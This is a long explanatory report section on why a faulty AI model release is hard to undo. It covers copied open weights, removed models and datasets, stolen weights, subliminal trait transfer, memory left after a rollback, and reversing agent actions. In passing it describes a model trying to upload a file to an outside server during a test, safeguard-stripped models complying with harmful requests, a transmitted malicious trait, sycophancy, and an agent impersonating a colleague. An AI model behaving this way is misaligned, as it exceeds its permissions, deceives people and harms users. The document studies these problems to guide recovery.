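The closest thing to evidence that support helps is a 2026 study described in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026). Researchers compiled 30 disruptions to AI companions on various platforms and tracked what people wrote on Reddit. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the disruptions, and several of these reactions were worse where users had received little help with the transition. But companies that offer little help may also make harsher changes, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

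Comparing Replika with GPT-5 doesn't settle whether advance notice reduces the backlash either. Negative posts rose by 25 percentage points after Replika's unannounced change and by 13 after the GPT-5 launch, which OpenAI had advertised. But Replika's users had signed up for a companion, and OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o surprised many people even though the GPT-5 launch had been advertised.

No published study has tested whether adjustable warmth consoles people who miss an old model. A provider could test this in a randomized trial the next time it retires a popular version. It could randomly give users 30 or 60 days' notice, offer half of each group a guided transfer of their history and preferred style, and count how many show signs of serious distress in the following month. If 2% show such signs without the guided transfer, detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 10,800 people per group,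 at the same significance level and power as for a staged rollout. Even a ChatGPT model with a 0.1% share would have enough users. Outside researchers can't run such a trial because only the provider can decide how much notice each user gets.

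## Open weights that have already been copied

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o, even from people who wanted to keep it, because every copy ran on servers that OpenAI or its partner Microsoft controlled. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can still correct the version it serves itself, but it no longer meets one of the five conditions for undoing a release, which is control of every running copy.

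### How copies outlast the original

Once the weights are on someone's computer, the software that runs them needs no internet connection or permission from the publisher, so the publisher can't switch them off. It usually can't tell how many copies are in use either. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and warn that download counts can understate or overstate use. A company that saves the file once and runs it on a thousand machines may count as one download, while an automated test system that fetches the same file every night adds hundreds.

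Some people who have the file publish it again. They may upload a *mirror*, which is an exact copy under another account or on another site, or share a torrent, which lets users' computers pass pieces of the file to one another without a central server. A torrent works until the last person stops sharing it, and the model's original publisher can't make people stop. Pirate Face, a site that lists open models as torrents, overstates this when it advertises links that "can never be taken down".

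A hosting site can recognise an exact copy of a model by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, but many copies are not exact. *Quantization*, for example, compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size, so the model can run on a cheaper machine. The compressed model behaves much like the original but has a different hash, so a search for the original's hash would miss it.

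Other people change the weights by fine-tuning the model. Some of them publish only an *adapter*, a small file of changes that works only with the original weights, which gives them a reason to keep the original available. People also merge models, in the simplest case by averaging their weights:

merged weights = *a* × (weights of model A) + (1 − *a*) × (weights of model B)

where *a* is between 0 and 1. If model A has a fault, the merged model may have all of it, part of it or none, and someone has to test the result to find out. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its makers took another model's weights and then trained, quantized or merged them, but not if they only reused its design. A publisher planning a recall could use the same definition, since a fault in the weights can pass to any model that inherits them.

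Deleting every copy of a version is much harder than reducing its use. Suppose 1,000 people hold independent copies and each has a 99% chance of deleting theirs on request. The chance that every copy is deleted is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. On average ten copies would survive, and any of them could be copied again. But if those ten people keep their copies to themselves, use of the model will still have fallen by about 99%.

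### The descendants of one release

Most large collections of open models are on Hugging Face, where uploaders can record which model theirs came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. Some families go nearly 40 generations deep. One release of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Only 18 of them, 13 quantized copies and five fine-tuned models, were made directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 all descended from two of those 18. IBM could have contacted everyone who built directly on its release and still missed most of the family.

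Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the most derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) puts the total at more than 170,000 by the end of November, about what that rate would produce. Alibaba's own figure is higher, at more than 300,000 derivatives of over 460 models (Fortune, 2026), and may include copies on other sites. Either figure gives an average of several hundred derivatives per Qwen model, although a few popular models probably account for most of them.

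These counts leave out models that were never published or whose makers did not record where they came from. They also include many models that hardly anybody uses. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026) reports that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total.

Information gets lost as models pass from one developer to the next. Laufer and his co-authors found that the licence had changed in 15% of 320,065 links between a parent model and its child. Most of the changes loosened the terms, sometimes in apparent breach of the original licence. A child's model card, the page that documents it, was on average about half as long as its parent's. If the publisher adds a warning to the original model's card, people who use a grandchild of that model may therefore never see it.

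### What the publisher can still do

A publisher that finds a fault in its open weights has several options, and each reaches different people.

| Step | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the download page | New users, and software that fetches the model from that page | Anyone with a saved copy or a link to a mirror |
| Change the licence of later versions | People who adopt those versions and respect the terms | People who keep the old version |
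| Publish a repaired version | Users who hear of the fault and want it fixed | Users who like the fault, and models already built on the faulty weights |
| Publish a warning | People who read the original page or the news | Many users of descendants |
| Ask hosting companies to stop serving the model | Customers who use it through those companies | People who run it on their own machines |

A new licence does little to restrict use of the old version. Apache 2.0, one of the most common licences for open models, grants anyone who follows its terms an irrevocable right to use and copy the work. A court order might stop a company that breaks a stricter licence, but the publisher would first have to find the company.

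A repaired version is most useful when the fault harms the user. SnipVote's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* (2026), an AI-written summary of a post by the AI company Cohere, describes a Qwen3.8 model that tried to upload a diagnostic file to a storage service in Beijing while running in a closed test environment. If the summary is accurate, most businesses running the model would want to install a version that didn't do this. But each business would have to learn about the problem, install the new weights and repeat its tests. A business that had fine-tuned the faulty weights would also have to redo the fine-tuning.

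People who want a model to help with crime have no reason to install a repair that makes it refuse. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after its safety training was removed. Anthropic sells competing closed models, but the finding is plausible because researchers described in 2024 how to remove refusals from open models.

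The publisher has far more control before it releases the weights. It could offer a new model only through its own servers for two or three months, while it can still roll back, and then publish the weights if no serious fault appears. GLM-5.3 came out on 4 September, and people had downloaded it 410,100 times within about a week, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. A fault found in the second week would have come too late for a recall. The publisher could also ask people to register before downloading, so that it can email them about faults. The emails wouldn't reach people who use mirrors, but they would reach many of the businesses that want to hear.

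### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image generator that Runway made in 2022 with funding from Stability AI. Its training images came from LAION, a large public research dataset. In December 2023, the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported that LAION contained links to images of child sexual abuse. LAION's maintainers withdrew the dataset, then published a cleaned version in August 2024. Thiel praised the improvement but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce such imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

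Cleaning the dataset could not change models already trained on it. Stanford had identified Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. It remained easy to download until late August 2024, when Runway removed it from Hugging Face. By then the model had been public for almost two years, and IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) notes that Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had also been hosting it.

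The removal caused problems for people who relied on Runway's page. In a Hugging Face forum thread, a user called aki0327 wanted the model for further training and asked for help because the page returned an error. Another user replied that Runway had deleted the repository and named another Hugging Face repository with the same content. PromptLayer's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* describes another copy, which Comfy-Org keeps for testing and historical reference. That copy includes a half-precision version and a file with the same hash as the original. Hugging Face could have used the hash to find and block exact copies, but it left at least some of them up.

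Runway gave other sites little reason to remove copies of the model. It called its own removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", and did not mention abuse imagery. Someone who read only that statement could reasonably conclude that the model was old and worth preserving. If Runway had named a fault and asked Hugging Face and Civitai to remove other copies, they might have complied. That would not have erased the model, but it would have made it harder to get.

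### Removals by hosting sites

Hosting sites can also remove models. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. In July 2025, 404 Media found about 5,000 models of real people from Civitai on Hugging Face, along with software for uploading Civitai models there in batches. Even if Civitai had deleted all 5,000, they would be at most about a tenth of the models it removed. The deletions may have made most of the others harder to get, though nobody knows how many of them users had saved privately or posted elsewhere.

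In a similar case involving a language model, Hugging Face took down a modified GLM-5.3 in early October 2026. Its uploader had removed the model's safeguards and advertised it for cyberattacks. When Stokel-Walker checked in November, the same uploader still had other models with weakened safeguards on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3. That July, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

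Whether such models are removed depends partly on the host's policy. Hugging Face bans models designed for breaking into systems, but a model without safeguards may have innocent uses, and the company did not explain why it removed one such model and left similar ones up. A clear rule would let it remove more. It could also act against the most popular copies first, since most people who want a modified model probably download one instead of making it. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that distributing such models to everyone is different.

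### What happened to two retracted face datasets

None of these cases includes a count of how many people kept using a model after its removal. The best measurement of that kind is of datasets. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied two datasets that researchers used to train systems for recognising people. Microsoft had published MS-Celeb-1M, a set of face photographs, and researchers at Duke University had published DukeMTMC, which came from videos of people on campus. Both groups withdrew their data in April 2019 after critics raised privacy concerns.

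Peng and his co-authors looked for remaining copies and read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something built from it.

| What remained after the retraction | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| The original | Available on two sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets with the original images | 5 | 2 |
| Public code repositories with models trained on it | 20 | None found |
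| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

If the sample was typical, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M about 270 times and DukeMTMC about 365 times in papers published in 2020. Some of those projects must have begun before the retraction, since research takes time to publish. But the 73 uses of DukeMTMC in 2020 were nearly two-thirds of all those Peng and his co-authors found in their sample, so the retraction clearly did not stop work quickly.

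DukeMTMC is the more instructive case because its original seems to have disappeared, yet people kept using it through derivatives. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng and colleagues counted at least 135 papers that used the data after its removal. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) reports that 116 of these used derived datasets. Removing every original copy would therefore have affected only a minority of those papers.

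Licence terms often weren't passed on either. Microsoft had restricted MS-Celeb-1M to non-commercial research, but only 3 of the 21 repositories offering models trained on it repeated that restriction. Microsoft also took the licence offline along with the data, which made the terms harder to find. It said it withdrew the dataset because "the research challenge is over", much as Runway later spoke of a planned deprecation. Peng and his co-authors recommend that creators state a retraction explicitly and try to make it visible wherever copies or derivatives remain.

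Use may fade over several years. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 Peng and his co-authors had found. But the later search used a different method, so some of the drop may come from projects it missed.

Withdrawn datasets are an imperfect guide to what happens with withdrawn models. Researchers keep using an old dataset so they can compare their results with earlier ones, whereas most people who use a language model would rather have a better one. But many researchers used withdrawn data even though they name their data in public and have reputations to protect, and people who run a withdrawn model privately face much less pressure to stop.

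### How irreversible an open release is

Defenders of open release can point out that many people use open models through companies that can withdraw them. 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, reports that open models handled almost a third of AI requests on the cloud platform Vercel in June 2026. If Vercel and a few similar companies dropped a harmful version, many users would lose it at once. Hugging Face (2026) found in its spring report that the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, so a site that closely watched a few hundred pages could limit much of the new copying.

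Hosts matter most for very large models. The biggest open models of early 2026 had up to 2.78 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. Few people can run a model that size at home, so most depend on a company that can. Small models run on laptops, so their users can do without a host. Lambert and Brand found that language models with fewer than 10 billion weights made up about three-quarters of the downloads they tracked. A criminal group or a government could also rent or buy the hardware for a large model, so hosts can do more about ordinary misuse than about a determined attacker.

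There is better evidence that users leave old models without being asked. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many models. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share of the open-model text processed there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, although Meta had not withdrawn its Llama models. The data cover only the ten busiest models each month, so "zero" means no Meta model was among them.

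Llama remained in use elsewhere, however. Its total downloads rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476 million by March 2026. Automated downloads inflate these totals, but people were still building on Llama, which was the base for 11% of new derivatives in February 2026. Customers of a hosting service can switch models by changing one line of code, while those who have built on the weights have more to redo, and people who want the faulty behaviour have no reason to switch.

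Another argument is that a dangerous version adds less risk as other models catch up with it. 凤凰网 reports that leading open models match the scores of the best closed ones on some benchmarks after two to five months. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the lag at less than a year. If several newer models can do everything a withdrawn one can, retrieving every copy of it would achieve little.

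That is a good argument about general abilities, but the comparison should be with other open models. A closed model with the same score may have classifiers that block dangerous requests, so an open one can be the first to offer the ability without them. The argument fails for faults specific to one version, such as a tendency to send files to an outside server, because newer models don't make that fault less harmful to people who still run that version. And if every publisher excuses its release by pointing to the others, the total risk can keep growing while each release seems to add almost nothing.

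Permanent copies also protect users from bad decisions by the provider. If a hospital runs its own copy of a model, the provider can't make that copy more flattering, redirect its alias to another version or retire it. The hospital has in effect pinned a version for as long as its hardware lasts, although it must find and fix faults itself. Outsiders can also keep testing an open model after its publisher loses interest, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can test the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. This argument rests more on how the software works than on data, but it needs little data. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) gives an example of a different benefit. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese open model to investigate. That shows an open model can be useful in an emergency, but not that copies often save users from a bad update.

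According to a summary on the blog Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* credits open weights with letting people adapt models to minority languages and keep sensitive data on their own devices, but says that publishers cannot recall weights once they are out. IISD, a sustainable development institute, highlights the report's finding that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. The cases above support the report's point about recall. Publishers and hosts can often reduce how many people use a bad version, especially if the model is large, but they can't count on removing it from anyone who wants to keep it.

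### Stolen weights

Closed models can have the same problem if their weights are stolen. The developer can roll back or retire the version it serves, but the stolen copy will still work, and it will run without the classifiers, usage limits and account bans that protect the hosted version.

A thief may keep a stolen model secret because it is valuable, so it might spread less than a published one. But it is harder to deal with in other ways, because the developer may not know about the theft and has no download page to remove or list of users to warn. If the thief later posts the file publicly, hosting sites can use its hash to find and remove copies, with the same limits as for open weights.

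Keeping old versions for a rollback gives a thief more to steal. A developer might therefore keep only the previous version on connected machines, guard it as carefully as the current one, and move older versions offline.

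## Outputs, memories and actions that outlast a version

The results of a model version's work remain after it is withdrawn, even if every copy of its weights is deleted. People still have its text in their documents and its code in their products. Other models may have trained on its answers, and agents running on it may have sent messages or moved money. Withdrawing the version therefore doesn't completely undo a bad release, because much of the harm continues after the version stops running.

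### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

The gap between withdrawing a release and repairing its effects is easier to measure in ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its protection program, and withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

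The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet downloaded the file, but it did little for the rest, because many crashed each time they started, before they could fetch a corrected version. Some recovered after repeated restarts. For most of the others, someone had to start the computer in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a long recovery key. At 15 minutes each, repairing all 8.5 million computers by hand would have taken about 2.1 million hours.

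CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July, six days after the release. The file had been available for less than a hundredth of that time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, and repairing the computers could not undo those cancellations.

A faulty chatbot doesn't usually stop its users' computers from starting, so most people can carry on as soon as the provider switches versions. But an AI developer may find the remaining damage harder to identify and fix than CrowdStrike did. The computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed were easy to spot and all needed the same file removed, whereas a chatbot's bad answers differ from one another and can look just like its good ones.

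### Text and code already in use

Suppose a chatbot gives wrong drug doses for children for a week, and a clinic copies one into a leaflet. A rollback corrects the chatbot's later answers, but the leaflet stays in the waiting room. The developer can't correct the leaflet and probably doesn't know it exists, so the clinic has to find the error itself or hear about it from someone else.

Code is easier to trace because programmers usually record every change, or commit, along with its author. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) used these records to find commits by five coding assistants in more than 6,000 projects on GitHub. The study ran automated checks on the code immediately before and after each commit to identify new problems, then checked whether those problems were still in the project's latest version. A company could search for the faults of one bad release in the same way if its records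 name the model version as well as the assistant.

Deleting everything the version wrote would be wasteful. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that programmers had reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, a rate 32% lower than for human commits. This suggests that most of the code is worth keeping, though reversion is a rough measure of quality because people often repair bad code with a later change instead. Because so few commits are reverted, a rare security fault could remain in products for years unless someone edits the code. If a version tended to omit the check on who may read a file, the company should search for that omission.

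### How a fault reaches a later model

Developers often train new models partly on text from older ones. A developer may reuse a bad version's answers as examples, or train on user conversations and ratings from when it was in use. Customers may have fine-tuned smaller models on its answers, and a competitor may have distilled it. Answers that users published online may also be included the next time developers collect training data from the web.

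The danger of training on faulty answers depends partly on how much other data is in the training set. Suppose a bad release left behind 10,000 faulty answers of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in all. They would make up one part in 2 million of a general training set of 10 trillion tokens, but 10% of a fine-tuning set of 100,000 answers. A developer should therefore check its own fine-tuning sets before it checks web data.

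No published study appears to have traced the effects of a bad release into a later model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* comes closest, but it investigates a harmless habit. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch.

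OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. While training it, the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors involving creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The habit also spread to answers outside that personality. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded habit, "especially if those outputs are reused in supervised fine-tuning or preference data". OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. But by the time it found the cause, it was already developing GPT-5.5, which had the same habit of mentioning goblins in early tests. As a temporary measure, OpenAI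 added an instruction to Codex and some other tools to limit references to creatures.

This is good evidence that a habit can outlast the setting that produced it, but weaker evidence that reused outputs passed the habit on, because the models may also have shared rewards and training methods. The fault was also unusually easy for OpenAI to trace, since anyone can count the word "goblin". If a model became slightly more likely to agree with users, that change would be much harder to trace from one model to the next.

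### Subliminal learning

Experiments on *subliminal learning* suggest that removing every training example that shows an old version's fault may not be enough to protect a new model. In a 2025 study, Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format and trained a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, a student based on GPT-4.1 nano chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

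Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it broadly malicious, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its answers before training a student on them. The student still gave harmful replies to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

Some simple mathematics helps to explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and giving the teacher its trait shifts its weights by a small amount δ. Its outputs on the number task then change by about *J*δ, where *J* is a matrix that records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce its squared error in copying those outputs, its weights move by

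η*J*ᵀ*J*δ

The overlap between this movement and the teacher's shift is η‖*J*δ‖², which is never negative. Copying the numbers therefore tends to move the student's weights in the direction of the teacher's shift, which also produces the love of owls. The argument doesn't guarantee that the trait will transfer, and it fails if the two models start from different weights. In the original experiments, traits mostly failed to transfer between different base models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began from the same weights.

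A larger test clarifies the role of the shared base. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on numbers generated by teacher models. They counted the runs in which a student preferred its teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
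|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base therefore makes the effect far stronger when a student learns from numbers, but it isn't essential. It matters less when the student learns the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which is another common form of distillation. When Tang and colleagues used that method, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs that shared a base had no consistent advantage.

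Using clean text from another source may not help with this kind of distillation. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment that trained students on a harmful teacher's probabilities for harmless text. Transfer was strongest when the text came from the teacher's own model family, but was still substantial when other models wrote it.

A teacher model may be able to pass on a hidden trait without supplying text or probabilities. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own outputs, which a judge model scored, and the judge's hidden trait could reach the student through those scores. A developer that has used a bad version to grade another model's answers should therefore set aside the grades as well as any text the bad version wrote.

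The effect may depend on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the weights instead. Tang and colleagues did transfer a trait by training all of the weights in a small model, so the effect does not always require LoRA.

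The other finding by Nief and colleagues may matter more in practice. They trained one student model with the standard system prompt of Qwen, the open model they used. The student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50% of answers under the same prompt, but in only 13% with no system prompt. A developer who tests a new model without the system prompt used in its training could therefore miss an inherited fault.

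These experiments mostly involve small models and preferences for animals. In some of the smallest models, the strongest transfer between different models came after so much training that the student's language got worse. Nobody has shown flattery or bad medical advice passing from a commercial release to its successor in this way. But developers often update a model several times from the same base, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-4o, and traits pass most easily through ordinary-looking text between models that share a base. A bad version's outputs may therefore be riskiest when the developer uses them to train its own next update.

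### Model collapse and AI text on the web

An earlier worry about AI-written training data was *model collapse*. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that when they trained each model on the previous model's outputs, quality fell from generation to generation and rare content disappeared. Much of the loss comes from sampling. A phrase that occurs once in 10,000 sentences has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000 sentences, and if it is absent, a model trained only on that sample can't learn it.

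Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers don't need to discard their real data. When they kept it and added each generation's outputs to it, their models did not collapse. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data is replaced each time. If the data accumulates, the error stays below about 1.64 times its first-generation level (the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...).

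Developers can therefore largely avoid model collapse by keeping real data in the training set. But real data only dilutes the faulty text from a bad release. Dilution may be enough in a huge general training set but not in a small fine-tuning set.

There is now a lot of AI text on the web to dilute. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applied several detectors to more than 5 million web pages and corrected for the detectors' errors. Hardly any pages contained AI-written text before 2022, but almost one in four did by August 2026. That figure includes pages with only one AI-written paragraph, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the web's text comes from AI.

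Estimates for new pages are higher. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-written text, cites a 2025 count in which the marketing company Ahrefs found AI content on 74% of 900,000 new pages. The two figures are compatible because most web pages are older.

AI text is most common on pages that few important pages link to, and less common on government and university sites than on commercial ones. Developers can avoid much of it by favouring well-linked pages, but they can't easily avoid text from one version of a model, because web pages rarely include the name of the model that helped write them.

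### Stored memory after a rollback

If a rollback restores the old weights and prompt but not the stored memory, the chatbot will still read whatever the bad version wrote there. Suppose a flattering version tells a user that their amateur theory is brilliant and stores this note: "The user has discovered a new law of physics and is leaving work to publish it." The restored version reads the note at the start of each conversation and may treat it as fact. After its April 2025 rollback, OpenAI said that user memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

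Restoring a copy of the memory from before the release removes the physics note, but it also removes the record of the penicillin allergy that the user mentioned the same afternoon. Deleting only the notes that the bad version wrote also removes the allergy record if that version wrote it.

Deleted notes can also survive in other forms. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing a document from a store leaves its influence in summaries and cached prompts made from it. If the restored version has already included the physics discovery in a new summary of the user's career, that summary will be labelled as the work of a sound version. To find the error, the software would need to have recorded which notes went into each summary.

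Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works related to agents with lasting memory and found a rollback mechanism in only 27. Engram, one promising design, keeps the original conversations and marks old facts as invalid instead of deleting them. It can also show what the memory contained on an earlier date. With a store like that, a developer could have the restored version read the original conversations and rewrite the affected notes.

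Having the restored version read users' past conversations might not cost much. For 10 million users with 5,000 tokens of conversation each, it would have to read 50 billion tokens, which would cost $50,000 at $1 per million. Keeping everyone's original conversations is a bigger problem because of privacy, and some users will have deleted theirs.

Even a perfect rewrite can't restore the old situation if the user has acted on the bad advice. If this user did resign, a note recording the resignation is correct and should stay. The restored version then has to help someone without a job, whom it would have advised differently a week earlier.

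### Undoing what an agent did

Agents can do harm through their actions as well as through the text they write. One way to repair this harm is to restore a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the agent's working state, such as its conversation, files and running programs. Another is to run a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Restoring a checkpoint can bring back a deleted file, but it can't recall a sent email, so the agent can only send a correction.

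*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes sorting actions by whether an agent can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and pairing each step with an inverse action where one exists. Tallam has not tested the design's rollback on working agents.

| What the agent did | Best remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a local file | Restore a checkpoint | Any work on the file since the checkpoint is missing |
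| Changed an address in a database | Write back the old address | Parcels have gone to the wrong house |
| Paid an invoice twice | Ask for a refund | The supplier may be slow to pay or refuse |
| Emailed a contract to the wrong client | Ask the client to delete it | The client has read it |
| Published a password | Change the password | Someone may already have used it |

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system that uses both methods. The system takes snapshots of an agent's local files and programs, and it passes the agent's database requests through an intermediary program. Before each change, this program saves the old values of the affected rows, and afterwards it records which rows changed. To roll back, it reverses the changes one at a time, starting with the latest. It blocks any request it can't reverse. In tests on system and database administration,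 the system added 1% to 3% to the time a task took.

The system relies on nobody else changing the same data before it restores the old values. That is reasonable when an agent notices a mistake within minutes. But if a developer discovers a bad release after a week, staff will have edited many of the same rows, and restoring the old values could erase their work. The prototype also reverses only database requests. Blocking every irreversible action would stop an agent from sending any email.

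Checkpoints can also help agents finish their work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point with its files and conversation restored and a note about what went wrong. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised the success rate of an agent running GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. Of 50 runs that had already got stuck, the agent completed 30% with the system and 8% without it. The system can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, so these results provide little evidence about repairing harm to other people.

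Restoring a checkpoint can cause an agent to repeat an action. *ACRFence* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends someone $500. Its software then returns to a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent tries again with a different reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment. The researchers surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed an action would take effect only once. A developer should keep a list of completed payments and messages where a rollback can't erase it, and have the software check the list before every retry.

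Restoring a checkpoint may also restore the plan that caused the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents and estimates that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35. In 56 others, the problem was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, and the restored agents would have followed it again. An AI model made these judgements and no human checked a sample, so the numbers are rough. The runs were also unusually easy to reverse, since 92 changed nothing on any shared or outside system.

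Wang and colleagues describe an agent that changed a shared system. In a simulated company, it had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would stop the waiting, but the account would still have the wrong name.

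A developer who rolls back a model has to deal with tasks that are still running. If the old version takes over a half-finished task, it inherits the bad version's plan and may carry it out. It would be safer to pause these tasks and have a person review any that can spend money or contact people.

Agents may be able to do some of the repair themselves. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 50 tasks that each began after an agent had done some harm. In one, the agent had posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. It deleted the message, checked who still had access, posted the file in the right channel and explained the error, though anyone who had already opened the file would have seen the information.

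To improve such repairs, Li and colleagues had an agent write ten plans and used a small model, trained on 1,130 human comparisons, to choose one. They estimated that people would prefer the result to the unaided agent's repair 67% of the time. This figure measures only people's preferences, which often differed. When two people rated the same pair of plans, their agreement was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raters tended to favour quick, narrowly targeted repairs over thorough ones. Such repairs may suit a misplaced message, but after a bad release they could leave less visible damage in place.

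### Cleaning up after a withdrawn version

Clean-up should begin with actions that could still cause harm, such as scheduled payments and unsent emails. The developer then has to find what the faulty version produced. If its logs record which version gave each answer, it can test all of that version's answers from the affected dates for the fault.

Suppose the version handled 300 million conversations and the fault appears in 0.5% of them, or 1.5 million. A classifier that catches 90% of the faulty conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would miss 150,000 faulty ones and flag 4.3 million conversations, fewer than a third of them faulty. Running the classifier might cost tens of thousands of dollars, but having people read each flagged conversation for one minute would take about 72,000 hours. The developer will probably have to review a sample and concentrate on the most dangerous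 subjects. It can't search conversations that it has deleted or promised not to keep.

To find a model's text outside its own systems, a developer needs a *watermark*, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that a detector can recognise. The developer must add the watermark before release, and each version needs a different pattern if the detector is to distinguish the bad version from its predecessor. Editing, translation and paraphrasing weaken the pattern, and short answers may contain too little of it to detect. A watermark could therefore help to remove the bad version's text from a large collection of web pages, but it would be poor evidence that the version wrote a single paragraph in a clinic's leaflet.

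The developer should then quarantine the version's answers, the ratings that users gave them and any scores the version gave to other models. This is easy with good labels, and the main drawback is the loss of useful data. In the example above, 99.5% of the conversations don't show the fault, but subliminal learning is a reason to quarantine those too, particularly if the next model will start from the same base. The developer can't quarantine answers that a competitor has already used to distill a model or that a customer keeps in a private fine-tuning set.

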